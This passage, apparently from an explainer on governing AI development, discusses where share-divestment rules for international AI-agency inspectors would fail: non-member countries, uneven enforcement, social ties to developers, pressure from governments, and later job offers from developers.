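| Invited witness | Can speak at once, after declaring both stakes | The same |

An inspector waiting to sell shares could usefully spend a few months training colleagues and developing test methods that do not rely on unpublished findings. But if the private developer held no tender offer for two years, the agency would have paid the inspector $400,000 in salary without getting any inspections done.

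### Where would the rule fail?

Clause 4 would not bind a developer in a country that stayed outside the treaty. The agency could still hire that developer's former staff, but it might have to wait years before they could inspect anything. It could ask them to donate their private shares to a charity, if the company allowed the transfer, but few people would give up $500,000 to take a job.

The rule would also be easier to enforce in some countries than in others. An inspector might keep shares hidden in a cousin's account in a country whose banks did not cooperate with the ethics office, while an honest colleague from a country with open records bore the full cost of selling.

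Selling shares does not end friendships or change opinions. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, who often have similar views about the risks of AI. An agency staffed entirely by former employees of three companies could miss the same problems as those companies, even if nobody owned shares. The agency would need people from other backgrounds on each team.

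A rule on shares also cannot remove pressure from governments. Tucker and colleagues point out that an international panel has to be independent of states as well as of industry. A Chinese inspector with no investments might still want an American developer to fail, and an American inspector might want to protect it. If either inspector refused to approve a training run, the other's government would probably suspect a national motive before a financial one.

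Finally, a developer could still reward a lenient inspector with a job and new equity once the one-year ban ended.
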